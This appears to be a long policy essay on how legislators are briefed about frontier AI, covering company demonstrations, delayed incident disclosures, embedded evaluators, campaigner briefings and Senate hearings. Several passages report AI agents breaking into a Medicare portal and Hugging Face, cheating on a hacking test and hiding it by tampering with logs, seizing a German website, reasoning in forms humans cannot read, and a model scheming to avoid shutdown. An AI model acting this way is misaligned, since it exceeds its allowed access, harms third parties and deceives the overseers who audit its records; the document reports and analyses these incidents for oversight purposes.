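Besides hacking, the members who attended discussed how to keep America's lead in computing power and how to stop China from getting advanced chips, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). They also asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it objected to the use of its technology in autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. President Trump had then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Anthropic had sued. Members asked whether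 the dispute was affecting other agencies, including CISA, which reportedly lacked full access to Mythos although the NSA had it.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in both subjects. Tighter chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and access for CISA would help it win back government business. After the demonstration, Garbarino said "it would be great if we could use it in our government service", and an aide said it was urgent to get the most advanced American models to federal agencies. Giving agencies access may well be good policy, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. But members had just heard about the tool from its vendor, and no public account of the session mentions anyone from the Pentagon or a chipmaker who could have argued the other side.

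Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined a meeting on 17 April between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, while the government was fighting Anthropic in court. The government wanted Anthropic's tools while calling the company a risk.

The committee followed up on the May demonstration. Its Democrats asked for a classified session with Anthropic, and Ogles's subcommittee had held a public hearing by 5 June. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), witnesses there stressed deploying American AI securely but also called for better basic cyber hygiene in state and local government, which any town can begin without access to Mythos. A closed briefing is probably most useful as preparation for such a hearing, where members can ask other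 witnesses about what they learned in private.

### Briefings for agencies' technology chiefs

Anthropic also briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May. The sessions dealt mainly with defending agency computer systems against attackers who use models like Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. Officials evidently continued to learn from the company despite the order to stop using its products.

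These officials can test some of what they hear. If a company warns about a type of flaw, an agency can search its own software for it, whereas a legislator has to trust the company or ask someone else. But technology chiefs also influence what their agencies buy, so a briefing on a new threat also introduces them to a product that can find it. The public learned of the sessions about a month later from anonymous sources.

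### The case for private briefings and the case against

Only the developer can show a legislator a model that the public cannot use. In May 2026, hardly anyone outside a small group of companies, agencies and researchers had tried Mythos, so no academic or campaigner could have demonstrated it to Congress. If China really was six to twelve months behind, Congress had reason not to wait for a general release.

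Secrecy also has legitimate uses. Demonstrating a break-in reveals a weakness that somebody could exploit, and a public hearing would broadcast it. In a closed briefing, a company can discuss a problem before it has a fix, and its staff can admit doubts that would look bad in a headline or a lawsuit. Members can ask elementary questions without a camera on them. Few of them have any technical training, so this may matter as much as protecting secrets.

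The objections to closed briefings are that nobody in the room can contradict the speaker, nobody outside can check what he said, and he usually wants something. The lack of a public record is especially a problem when a company changes its account. Because Anthropic published its July account of its models' break-ins, everyone could see in September which parts it had withdrawn. If it had given the July account only in a closed briefing, legislators would have had to rely on their notes to tell what had changed.

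After a hearing in June 2025, Representative Seth Moulton sent Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark a written question about which norms should govern the military use of AI. Congress published Clark's written answer in *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025). Military use later became the subject of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Because the answer is public, anyone can hold the company to it, which they can't do with what Graham and Tilstra told members in May about the dispute.

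A company that warns about danger may still be acting in its own interest. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. A company can sincerely believe in a risk and still prefer the remedy that suits it best. So a policymaker can give a fair amount of weight to a company's account of what a model did in a test, and much less to its view of which law should follow.

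Agency briefers are not neutral either. Staff at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's supposedly independent centre for testing AI models, were reporting informally to a White House office by November 2026, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This does not make their test results wrong, but a legislator briefed by them should ask who saw the findings first and whether anyone wanted them changed.

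### Late disclosure in Australia

Briefings depend on the people with the information choosing to share it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the government's payments agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

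Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and TechCrunch, reports that the Australian government heard about the break-in 84 days after it happened. OpenAI noticed it in mid-August, while reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face breach. On 10 September, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public Services Australia inbox that staff checked once a day. Altman had met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, earlier that month but, according to Marles, had not mentioned the break-in.

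Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Wanting to finish the investigation was a poor reason for silence, because the victim could have been checking its own systems in the meantime.

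Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that the government also lost time. Services Australia read OpenAI's email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A legal deadline might have saved most of the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email, but not the two months before the discovery or the twelve days that then passed before the agency asked for details. To avoid those delays, a government needs companies that monitor their tests properly and an emergency contact that somebody watches around the clock.

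In a case similar to Australia's, OpenAI officials knew weeks before the public did that the company's agents had hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report cited in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

### Negotiations that Congress did not see

Governments also keep information from legislators. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a security concern without giving details, and later described it as a narrow jailbreak finding. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department and the company then negotiated in private for eighteen days before full access returned.

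Six days after the order, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to ask why the administration had imposed it and whether other companies should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). Five Democratic senators, including Warner and Mark Kelly, were still asking in a letter on 3 August (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but complained that nobody could predict what the government would do next and that officials who use powers delegated by Congress must keep Congress informed.

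The senators' nine questions included whether independent experts could take part in testing models and how officials record the changes they ask a company to make, including informal requests. OpenAI, which never faced a public order, had changed its GPT-5.6 models before release at the government's request, Claims Journal reported. If officials make such requests by telephone and keep no record, a later Congress will have little chance of finding out what they asked for.

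The rules for testing also stayed private. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new process whose details were largely confidential. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the still unpublished text, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

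Schumer, by then Senate minority leader, asked in September for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted officials to explain how they test frontier models, what they are doing to keep advanced chips from China, and how they plan to protect hospitals, power grids and other services from AI-enabled attacks. His announcement gave no date for the briefing and named no officials who would attend, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026).

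A classified briefing suits the details of a planned cyber defence but suits the testing framework less well, because senators who learned the framework's contents that way might be unable to say publicly what was wrong with it. The five senators took a better approach in August, when they asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex only if necessary.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

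Private disclosure can also work well. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government before telling the public. The statement does not identify the algorithms or methods, and says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

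Few people would want the details read out at a hearing. The government also had people who could check the claim. Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from the Americans and confirmed that it was new and valid, as The Record reported that month in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer, safer standards faster. Policymakers could therefore act on the news without relying only on the two companies' word, and outsiders could see some of the response, though not the discovery itself.

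Incentives may explain much of the difference from the Medicare case. The cryptography findings were an achievement, and the flaws were in someone else's mathematics, whereas in Australia OpenAI had to report its own failure to the victim. Companies sometimes volunteer their failures, as Anthropic did in July, but a government would be unwise to assume from the December disclosure that it will hear about the next accident as promptly.

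### Evaluators inside the companies

Placing outside evaluators inside the companies is a partial remedy. Evaluators with access to internal systems can tell policymakers things that previously only the developer could, and they did not build or sell the model. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

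OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay matters to legislators because a report that appears a month after a vote is of little use to them.

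METR's first big report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. A legislator reading the report therefore gets the conclusion but has to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

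That is still much better than having to trust Anthropic. METR also said publicly that a risk report Anthropic had issued in August understated the acceleration, and no one in a closed company briefing could have said so. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

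Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

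### Questions to ask in the room

A policymaker will not get through all of these questions in a half-hour meeting with a company or an agency. The second and third are the hardest to answer with a prepared presentation.

- What would you like us to do after this meeting, and what would you gain from it? If the answer involves chips, contracts or a competitor, who would argue against you, and when can we hear from them?
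- Which incidents do you know about that you have not yet reported to the victim, to a regulator or to us? Marles had no reason to ask Altman this in September, but any minister who meets a developer now has one.
- What do you still not know, and which part of your account is most likely to change?
- Was the demonstration typical? How many attempts failed before the one we saw, did the model have its normal safeguards, and what could a competent person have done with older tools?
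- How does this model differ from the strongest one you are using internally?
- Who outside the company has checked this? Will you let us speak to them without you, and what did you remove from their report?
- For an agency, which of these judgements rest on your own evidence and which on what a company told you? Did anyone outside the agency see or change your findings first?
- What exactly must we keep secret, for how long, and why? Will you send a written version of the rest, so that members who are absent today can read it and others can challenge it?

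## Taking briefings from independent experts and campaigners

A policymaker who has heard a company's account needs to check it with someone outside the company. Outsiders are easy to find, since academics, investigators and campaign groups also ask for private meetings. Most of them want something too, and many are issue advocates, who present evidence to narrow the choice to a policy they favour. The Office of Technology Assessment tried instead to be an honest broker. A policymaker can learn a lot from issue advocates as long as she knows that they are advocates.

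### Senator Sanders's briefing

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The hour-long briefing was scheduled for 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). Sanders's letter to his colleagues cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warning had spread widely online. Coxon had suggested pausing AI development, and Sanders was already backing legislation to do that when he chose the speakers.

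The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. At the Senate's AI Insight Forums in 2023, by contrast, technology executives attended, and senators asked them what rules they could accept.

Of the three speakers, Cotra knew most about the July breach of Hugging Face. She was one of the independent researchers who had investigated it, and the evaluator METR had published their findings on 26 August. She could tell senators what the investigators had seen and what they had taken on OpenAI's word. The Next Web hoped that senators would also hear about the German website that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. No monitoring system caught the hijacking, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet.

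Hinton shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's models, and he quit Google to warn about the risks, as Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) noted. He could speak first-hand about how the methods work and how Google behaved until he left in 2023, but he had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's tests in 2026. His forecast that people may lose control of AI deserves weight as expert judgement, but it isn't testimony in the way Cotra's account of the breach was.

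Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for more caution in AI development. He knows the research and the policy debate, and he is an issue advocate for an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the US agency that approves medicines.

The whole Senate was invited, but nobody appears to have published a list of the senators who came, and there is no transcript. Attendance could have been anything from a few senators and some aides to a full room. For the classified briefing in July 2023, reporters had a figure of about 70 senators.

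There is also little evidence of any effect. Three days later, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) reported Tegmark's view that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously. He may well have been right, but he was one of the speakers and may have mistaken senators' usual politeness to guests for concern.

Even if the mood did change, it would be hard to credit the briefing, because so much else happened that month. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that Coxon resigned on 8 September and that Dario Amodei called for a slowdown the weekend before the briefing, a call Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed. OpenAI disclosed more safety breaches on the day of the briefing, and Google admitted two days later that its Gemini models had hacked three companies. In the same week, Sanders also appeared at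 a conference in Washington (CBS News, *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*). A week after the briefing, he and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), but his own briefing is unlikely to have been what persuaded him.

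Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counted 42 senators in the next Congress who had made public statements taking catastrophic risk from AI seriously. An AI model did the first grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators' grades. The count is useful for finding out where a senator stands, but it doesn't show who or what led her to that position either.

### ControlAI's briefings

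ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its staff meet legislators one at a time, unlike Sanders, who gathered senators for one hour. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024.

Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who used to work with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, an institute in Quebec, does most of this work in Canada. He reports in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, written as Ishual (2026), that he gave more than 200 briefings to more than 135 lawmakers between July 2025 and late November 2026. He counts only lawmakers he briefed for at least half an hour. That is nearly a third of the Canadian parliament, by his figures for the size of its two chambers. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly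 back the group's statement.

Outsiders can partly check the number of meetings against lobbying records. Lobbied's page *Samuel Buteau* listed 114 communications in the year to July 2026, with dates and the names of the politicians. The page covers a shorter period than Buteau's total, and one entry can name several lawmakers, so the two figures need not match.

Dividing 40 supporters by 135 lawmakers gives about 30 per cent, but this figure doesn't measure persuasion.

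The lawmakers chose whether to be briefed, and those who accepted a meeting about the dangers of superintelligence were probably more open to the message than colleagues who ignored the email. There is also no comparison group. ControlAI's Canadian statement became public in June 2026, weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, and some later signatories might have signed after reading the news whether or not Buteau had visited them.

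Some signatories may never have met him. Lawmakers can join by email, and ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists one MP, Martin Champoux, as signing on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. Champoux's colleagues may have discussed the statement at length or barely noticed it.

A signature is weak evidence of understanding. The statement calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. A signatory who understood it could explain what inspectors would look for and what should happen if a country refused to let them in, but someone can sign simply because a respected colleague did. The ratio can also understate agreement, since a minister may agree with the whole statement but be unable to sign it because her government has not adopted it.

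The lawmakers who make time to meet campaigners often do not decide which bills advance, so ten meetings with backbenchers may matter less than one with the chair of the right committee. *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, an account of another Canadian group that works on AI safety, acknowledges that superintelligence "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa", although more and more parliamentarians and officials have been briefed and have expressed sincere concern.

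ControlAI's record in Britain is longer and better documented. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its British statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings in sixteen months. The authors declare a conflict of interest, because they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI and they let ControlAI comment on their draft.

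They estimate that about 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after meeting its staff. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different politicians of this kind, that rate would yield about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 must have come some other way. They confirm that some politicians signed without a meeting, and they credit five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

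An earlier count gave a lower rate. Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI up to mid-May 2025, and reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about one in three signed. The briefings may have improved since. Signing is also easier when many others already have, which would raise the rate even if the briefings hadn't changed.

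The British and Canadian supporters signed different texts, so adding them together would be a mistake. The British statement describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but not for a ban.

Some parliamentarians have done more than sign. lgonza reports two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, though the Commons had not considered it by the time of writing. Co-sponsorship is better evidence of commitment than a name on a website, because an MP has to be ready to defend legal text she has put her name to.

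### How campaigners run a briefing

Most of these meetings begin with an unsolicited email. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, and writing to everyone worked better than she had expected. When nobody answered, she wrote again, because she thought success depended on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She says nobody got angry and some people thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she asked which colleague she should see next.

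Constituents can get access to legislators more easily. *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to AI UK* describes how three people from Oxford wrote to their MP using a template from the campaign group PauseAI UK. They expected ten minutes with the MP and got 45.

ControlAI's briefings in Britain also usually last forty-five minutes. García Martínez opens by handing over a one-sentence statement from 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and lets the parliamentarian read the list of Nobel laureates and company heads who signed it. If she simply asserted that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would reasonably ask why a stranger should know. She then explains why developers don't fully understand their own models. She avoids jargon and uses phrases that a politician can repeat to a voter, such as "AI is grown, not built".

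She also brings newspaper articles, which the parliamentarian usually asks to keep. Polls help too, because they suggest that voters care.

The request comes towards the end. In *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, García Martínez (2026) recalls that one parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to say they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". She has since mentioned possible next steps earlier in meetings. A clear request also helps campaigners judge how a meeting went, because politicians are polite and seldom say they are unconvinced. ControlAI looks instead at whether they sign, introduce a colleague or offer to sponsor an event.

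All this is good salesmanship, and García Martínez openly borrows from sales. In one meeting an MP offered to fetch coffee, and her colleague accepted despite a long queue, thinking that rushing would make it harder to build a relationship. Such trust makes a second meeting easier, but it doesn't make the claims in the first any more likely to be right. García Martínez herself writes that policymakers should care about the issue and not just like the messenger.

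### Briefing staff

Staff often matter more than the member they work for, because they decide what information reaches the member. British MPs usually have three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. García Martínez found staff slightly more familiar with AI than their employers and more willing to say what they hadn't understood. She tries out new arguments on staff first.

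In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Akash and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk that Akash, a campaigner, held with congressional staff in Washington in May and June 2023. Many staffers asked whether he had draft legislation. Halfway through the meetings, he began bringing a printed page explaining his organisation and its proposals, and he wished he had done so from the start. He thought his main effect was to move AI up the offices' lists of priorities. Since an aide may have a hundred items on such a list, he believed that raising the subject again could help.

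He was probably right about the list, but repetition can mislead an aide as well as remind her. If one group visits five times with the same evidence, that evidence becomes more familiar, but she still has only one body of it. She can guard against this by writing down after each visit what was new, who could confirm it, and what the visitor asked for.

Someone briefing staff can help by bringing a single page with a source and date beside every factual claim, so that an aide can check it and pass it on without rewriting it. Aides also welcome draft legislative text, but they need to know why each definition is there because their member will have to defend it. Any request should fit what the member can do. A member of the committee that handles the bill can propose an amendment, while another member might sign a letter or ask a question at a hearing.

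The page should also name a competent person who disagrees and explain why in a sentence. Campaigners may fear that this weakens their case, but a good aide will look for such a person anyway. The briefer should write again when the facts change. For example, anyone who told an office in August that a faulty test set-up explained Anthropic's break-ins should have sent it a correction in September.

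### What speaks for these briefings, and what speaks against them

Independent briefers have no AI model to sell. Several British parliamentarians and their staff told García Martínez that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear from somebody who dealt with the risks. Ministers hear even more from industry. lgonza counts 314 ministerial meetings about AI at Britain's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, with nearly nine industry voices for each one from outside industry. ControlAI had none of those meetings. lgonza rightly adds that meeting companies is part of a minister's job, but a backbencher who meets a campaigner hears from someone outside the dominant lobby.

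Outsiders can also say things that people with a career in government avoid. When ControlAI first showed its British statement to staff and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred parliamentarians have since done so. This shows that the staff and MPs had misjudged what politicians would say in public, though not that extinction is likely. A policymaker who hears only from cautious advisers may never learn that serious scientists consider extinction a risk.

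But advocates choose the evidence they present. The articles that García Martínez lists as handouts include one on a "scheming" ChatGPT that tried to avoid being shut down and another on a "race to human extinction". The first concerns real research by Apollo Research, a group that tests models, but the researchers had deliberately built situations in which deception would help a model reach its goal. They wanted to know whether models could scheme, and a busy MP can't judge from a headline how often they would do so in ordinary use. The 2023 statement is also limited as evidence. Altman and Amodei signed it, but both run companies that are trying to build ever more powerful AI, so their signatures support taking the risk seriously but not a ban.

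ControlAI would presumably reply that companies choose their evidence too, and that it at least says what it wants. This is a fair answer, because a declared bias is easier to allow for, and lawmakers can respond as they would to a company, by asking for the best evidence on the other side. The answer is weaker when a campaigner presents a disputed judgement as settled. García Martínez writes that superintelligence "cannot be developed safely or controllably", which many of the people trying to develop it would deny. Lawmakers should hear that experts disagree about this.

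Campaigners also have funders and professional ties. Gabriel Alfour, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had helped to found ControlAI, is also chief technology officer and co-founder of Conjecture, an AI safety research firm, according to the House of Commons of Canada transcript. Such a firm could gain from rules that raise demand for safety work. That gain would be tiny compared with what OpenAI or Google could lose from a ban, and donors to a campaign against superintelligence will not usually profit if the campaign succeeds. Funding is still worth asking about, because a group that depends on a few donors may find it hard to change its position.

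Legislators in different countries hear from some of the same experts, which can make agreement look wider than it is. Hinton endorsed ControlAI's Canadian statement, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the group's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), credits its work for a series of Canadian hearings at which Tegmark testified. A US senator and a Canadian MP who compared the advice they received might think it came from two separate groups of experts.

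The most serious complaint about the Sanders briefing is that none of the announced speakers was known for doubting the danger. Its defenders can answer that an hour is short, that senators hear from companies and the White House all the time, and that balance across a year matters more than balance in one briefing. But the briefing lacked an independent expert who thinks that loss of control is unlikely, or that a pause would do more harm than good. Inviting a company would not have filled that gap, since Amodei and Altman were themselves calling for a slowdown that week. Including such an expert would not have weakened Cotra's findings about the breach, and senators could have seen which of the three speakers' claims held up when challenged.

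### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026, 26 House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Smalley reports that the caucus plans to bring together AI developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers and help them work out solutions. It also wants to build lasting relationships with outside experts and equip members outside the relevant committees to contribute to AI bills.

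Hearing the three kinds of speaker at the same session could fix much of what is wrong with separate briefings, because each would speak in front of people able to contradict them. The caucus's fact sheet includes the claim that AI tools "have drastically reduced the technical skills required for offensive cyber operations", which would be a good subject for a first session. Members could ask all three speakers how large the reduction is, for which kinds of attack, and how they know.

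Much depends on who picks the independent expert. If the caucus always invites people who share its founders' concerns, its briefings will have the same gap as the Sanders briefing, though a company will take part too. The caucus's members are also self-selected. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, which is notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. But the 26 members make up about 6 per cent of the House, and colleagues who think the danger is exaggerated have little reason to join.

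A caucus is also an informal group of members. It cannot amend a bill or order anyone to attend, so a company that does not want to be contradicted in front of legislators can decline, as Altman did when a Senate committee invited him in September.

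## Holding public hearings and collecting written evidence

A congressional committee, unlike a caucus, can subpoena a witness. Senator Hawley invited Altman to his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September 2026 without issuing a subpoena, so Altman was free to decline. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived just five days earlier and that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The company was evidently talking to Congress often, but in meetings that left no public record.

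### How a hearing works

The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides the subject and picks most of the witnesses. The rules of both chambers let the minority demand a day for its own witnesses, but it usually accepts one or two places on the chair's panel instead. In September 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee discussed whether federal law should override state AI rules. The Republicans' three witnesses all argued that it should, while Democratic members and witnesses defended state law, according to *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The chair called it "perhaps the last" hearing before members met to amend and vote on legislation. A hearing like this presents each party's best case, but most members have probably chosen a side by then.

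Congress held four AI hearings that week, none of them mainly about AI security risk. According to Akin Gump, the same Brookings Institution fellow spoke at two of them. Committees working separately can end up relying on the same few experts.

Each witness files written testimony before the hearing, then summarises it aloud in about five minutes, leaving out some of the detail. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers the Hugging Face breach, patterns across the industry and ways to anticipate the next incident. A senator's aide who reads the written testimony beforehand can suggest questions that the summary won't answer.

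Members then take turns questioning the witness, usually for five minutes each, including the answers. A senator who speaks for four minutes therefore leaves one minute for the reply. Afterwards members can send written questions for the record, as Representative Moulton did when he asked Anthropic's Jack Clark about military AI. Written questions suit technical matters because staff have time to word them carefully and the witness can look up figures. But the company's lawyers also have time to work on the answer, which may arrive after others have turned to different issues.

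People who are not invited to testify can ask a member to put their statement in the record. British select committees make this easier by publishing a call for evidence and accepting written submissions from anyone.

Few members may attend a hearing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the official record of a hearing on AI in cyber operations, lists two senators as present. Absent members can later read what the witnesses said, which they could not do after the Mythos demonstration in May 2026. But the official record is slow to appear. The Government Publishing Office was still preparing the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026) in February 2026, five months after the hearing. Until it is published, people rely on the video and on unofficial transcripts, such as Tech Policy Press's *House Subcommittee on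 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

### The hearing on rogue AI agents

Hawley's subcommittee is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. No single committee is responsible for AI, so an interested chair of almost any committee can hold a hearing on it. Hawley called five witnesses, and the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the hearing's official page, links to their written testimony. Chris Painter is president of METR, which evaluates AI models and published an investigation of the breach in August. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which also tests models. Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown University. Kurt Gaudette is a senior vice president at Dragos, a company that protects industrial computer systems. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small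 nonprofit that forecasts AI development.

Painter described the scale of the breach to senators. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of hacking skills, Liu reports. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of a larger effort to cheat on the test, which the agents then spent days trying to hide, partly by interfering with logs. This matters for rules on incident reports because a company's records may be incomplete if its models have tampered with them.

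The senators also learned how limited the independent evidence was. In his five-minute statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo said that several groups of agents had gone rogue and that one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI let METR investigate only one of these incidents and gave it six days on the premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. A senator who had heard only Painter's precise figures might have assumed that METR had seen everything.

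Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, got probably the most useful answer of the afternoon when he asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and in ways they did not fully understand. Hobbhahn added that nobody had a reliable technical solution. Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to monitor it, and Hobbhahn was asking Congress to require developers to keep that reasoning readable. Gallego got a useful answer because he asked a short question that called for a date, which left little room for a prepared speech.

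Gaudette's evidence was less dramatic but easier to act on. He said AI was mostly making existing attacks on industrial systems faster and easier. In one case, an AI system directed an attacker towards the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its equipment's default passwords. Many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, so Congress could reduce this risk without resolving any questions about frontier models.

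The day before the hearing, Hawley had announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to them too. Ohm testified that hacking laws often require proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person meant the attack to happen. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and the businesses that deploy agents, with strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault) for deaths and serious injuries. Even when a chair has already decided to legislate, a hearing can show him where his bill might fail in court.

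### What was missing from the hearing

LaCasse reports that the witnesses mostly agreed that AI systems would outgrow their developers' ability to control them. None worked for a frontier developer, and none was there to argue that the danger was exaggerated. The panel resembled Senator Sanders's private briefing two weeks earlier in this respect, but its testimony was public, so anyone who disagrees with Painter or Kokotajlo can look up what they said and publish a reply.

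The disagreement came from the senators themselves, who were most divided over China. Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst argued that America must not fall behind China, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that limits at home would put the country at a disadvantage. Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents operate freely. None of the five witnesses specialized in China. A sixth witness who knew how Beijing regulates AI might have helped the debate more than a second forecaster.

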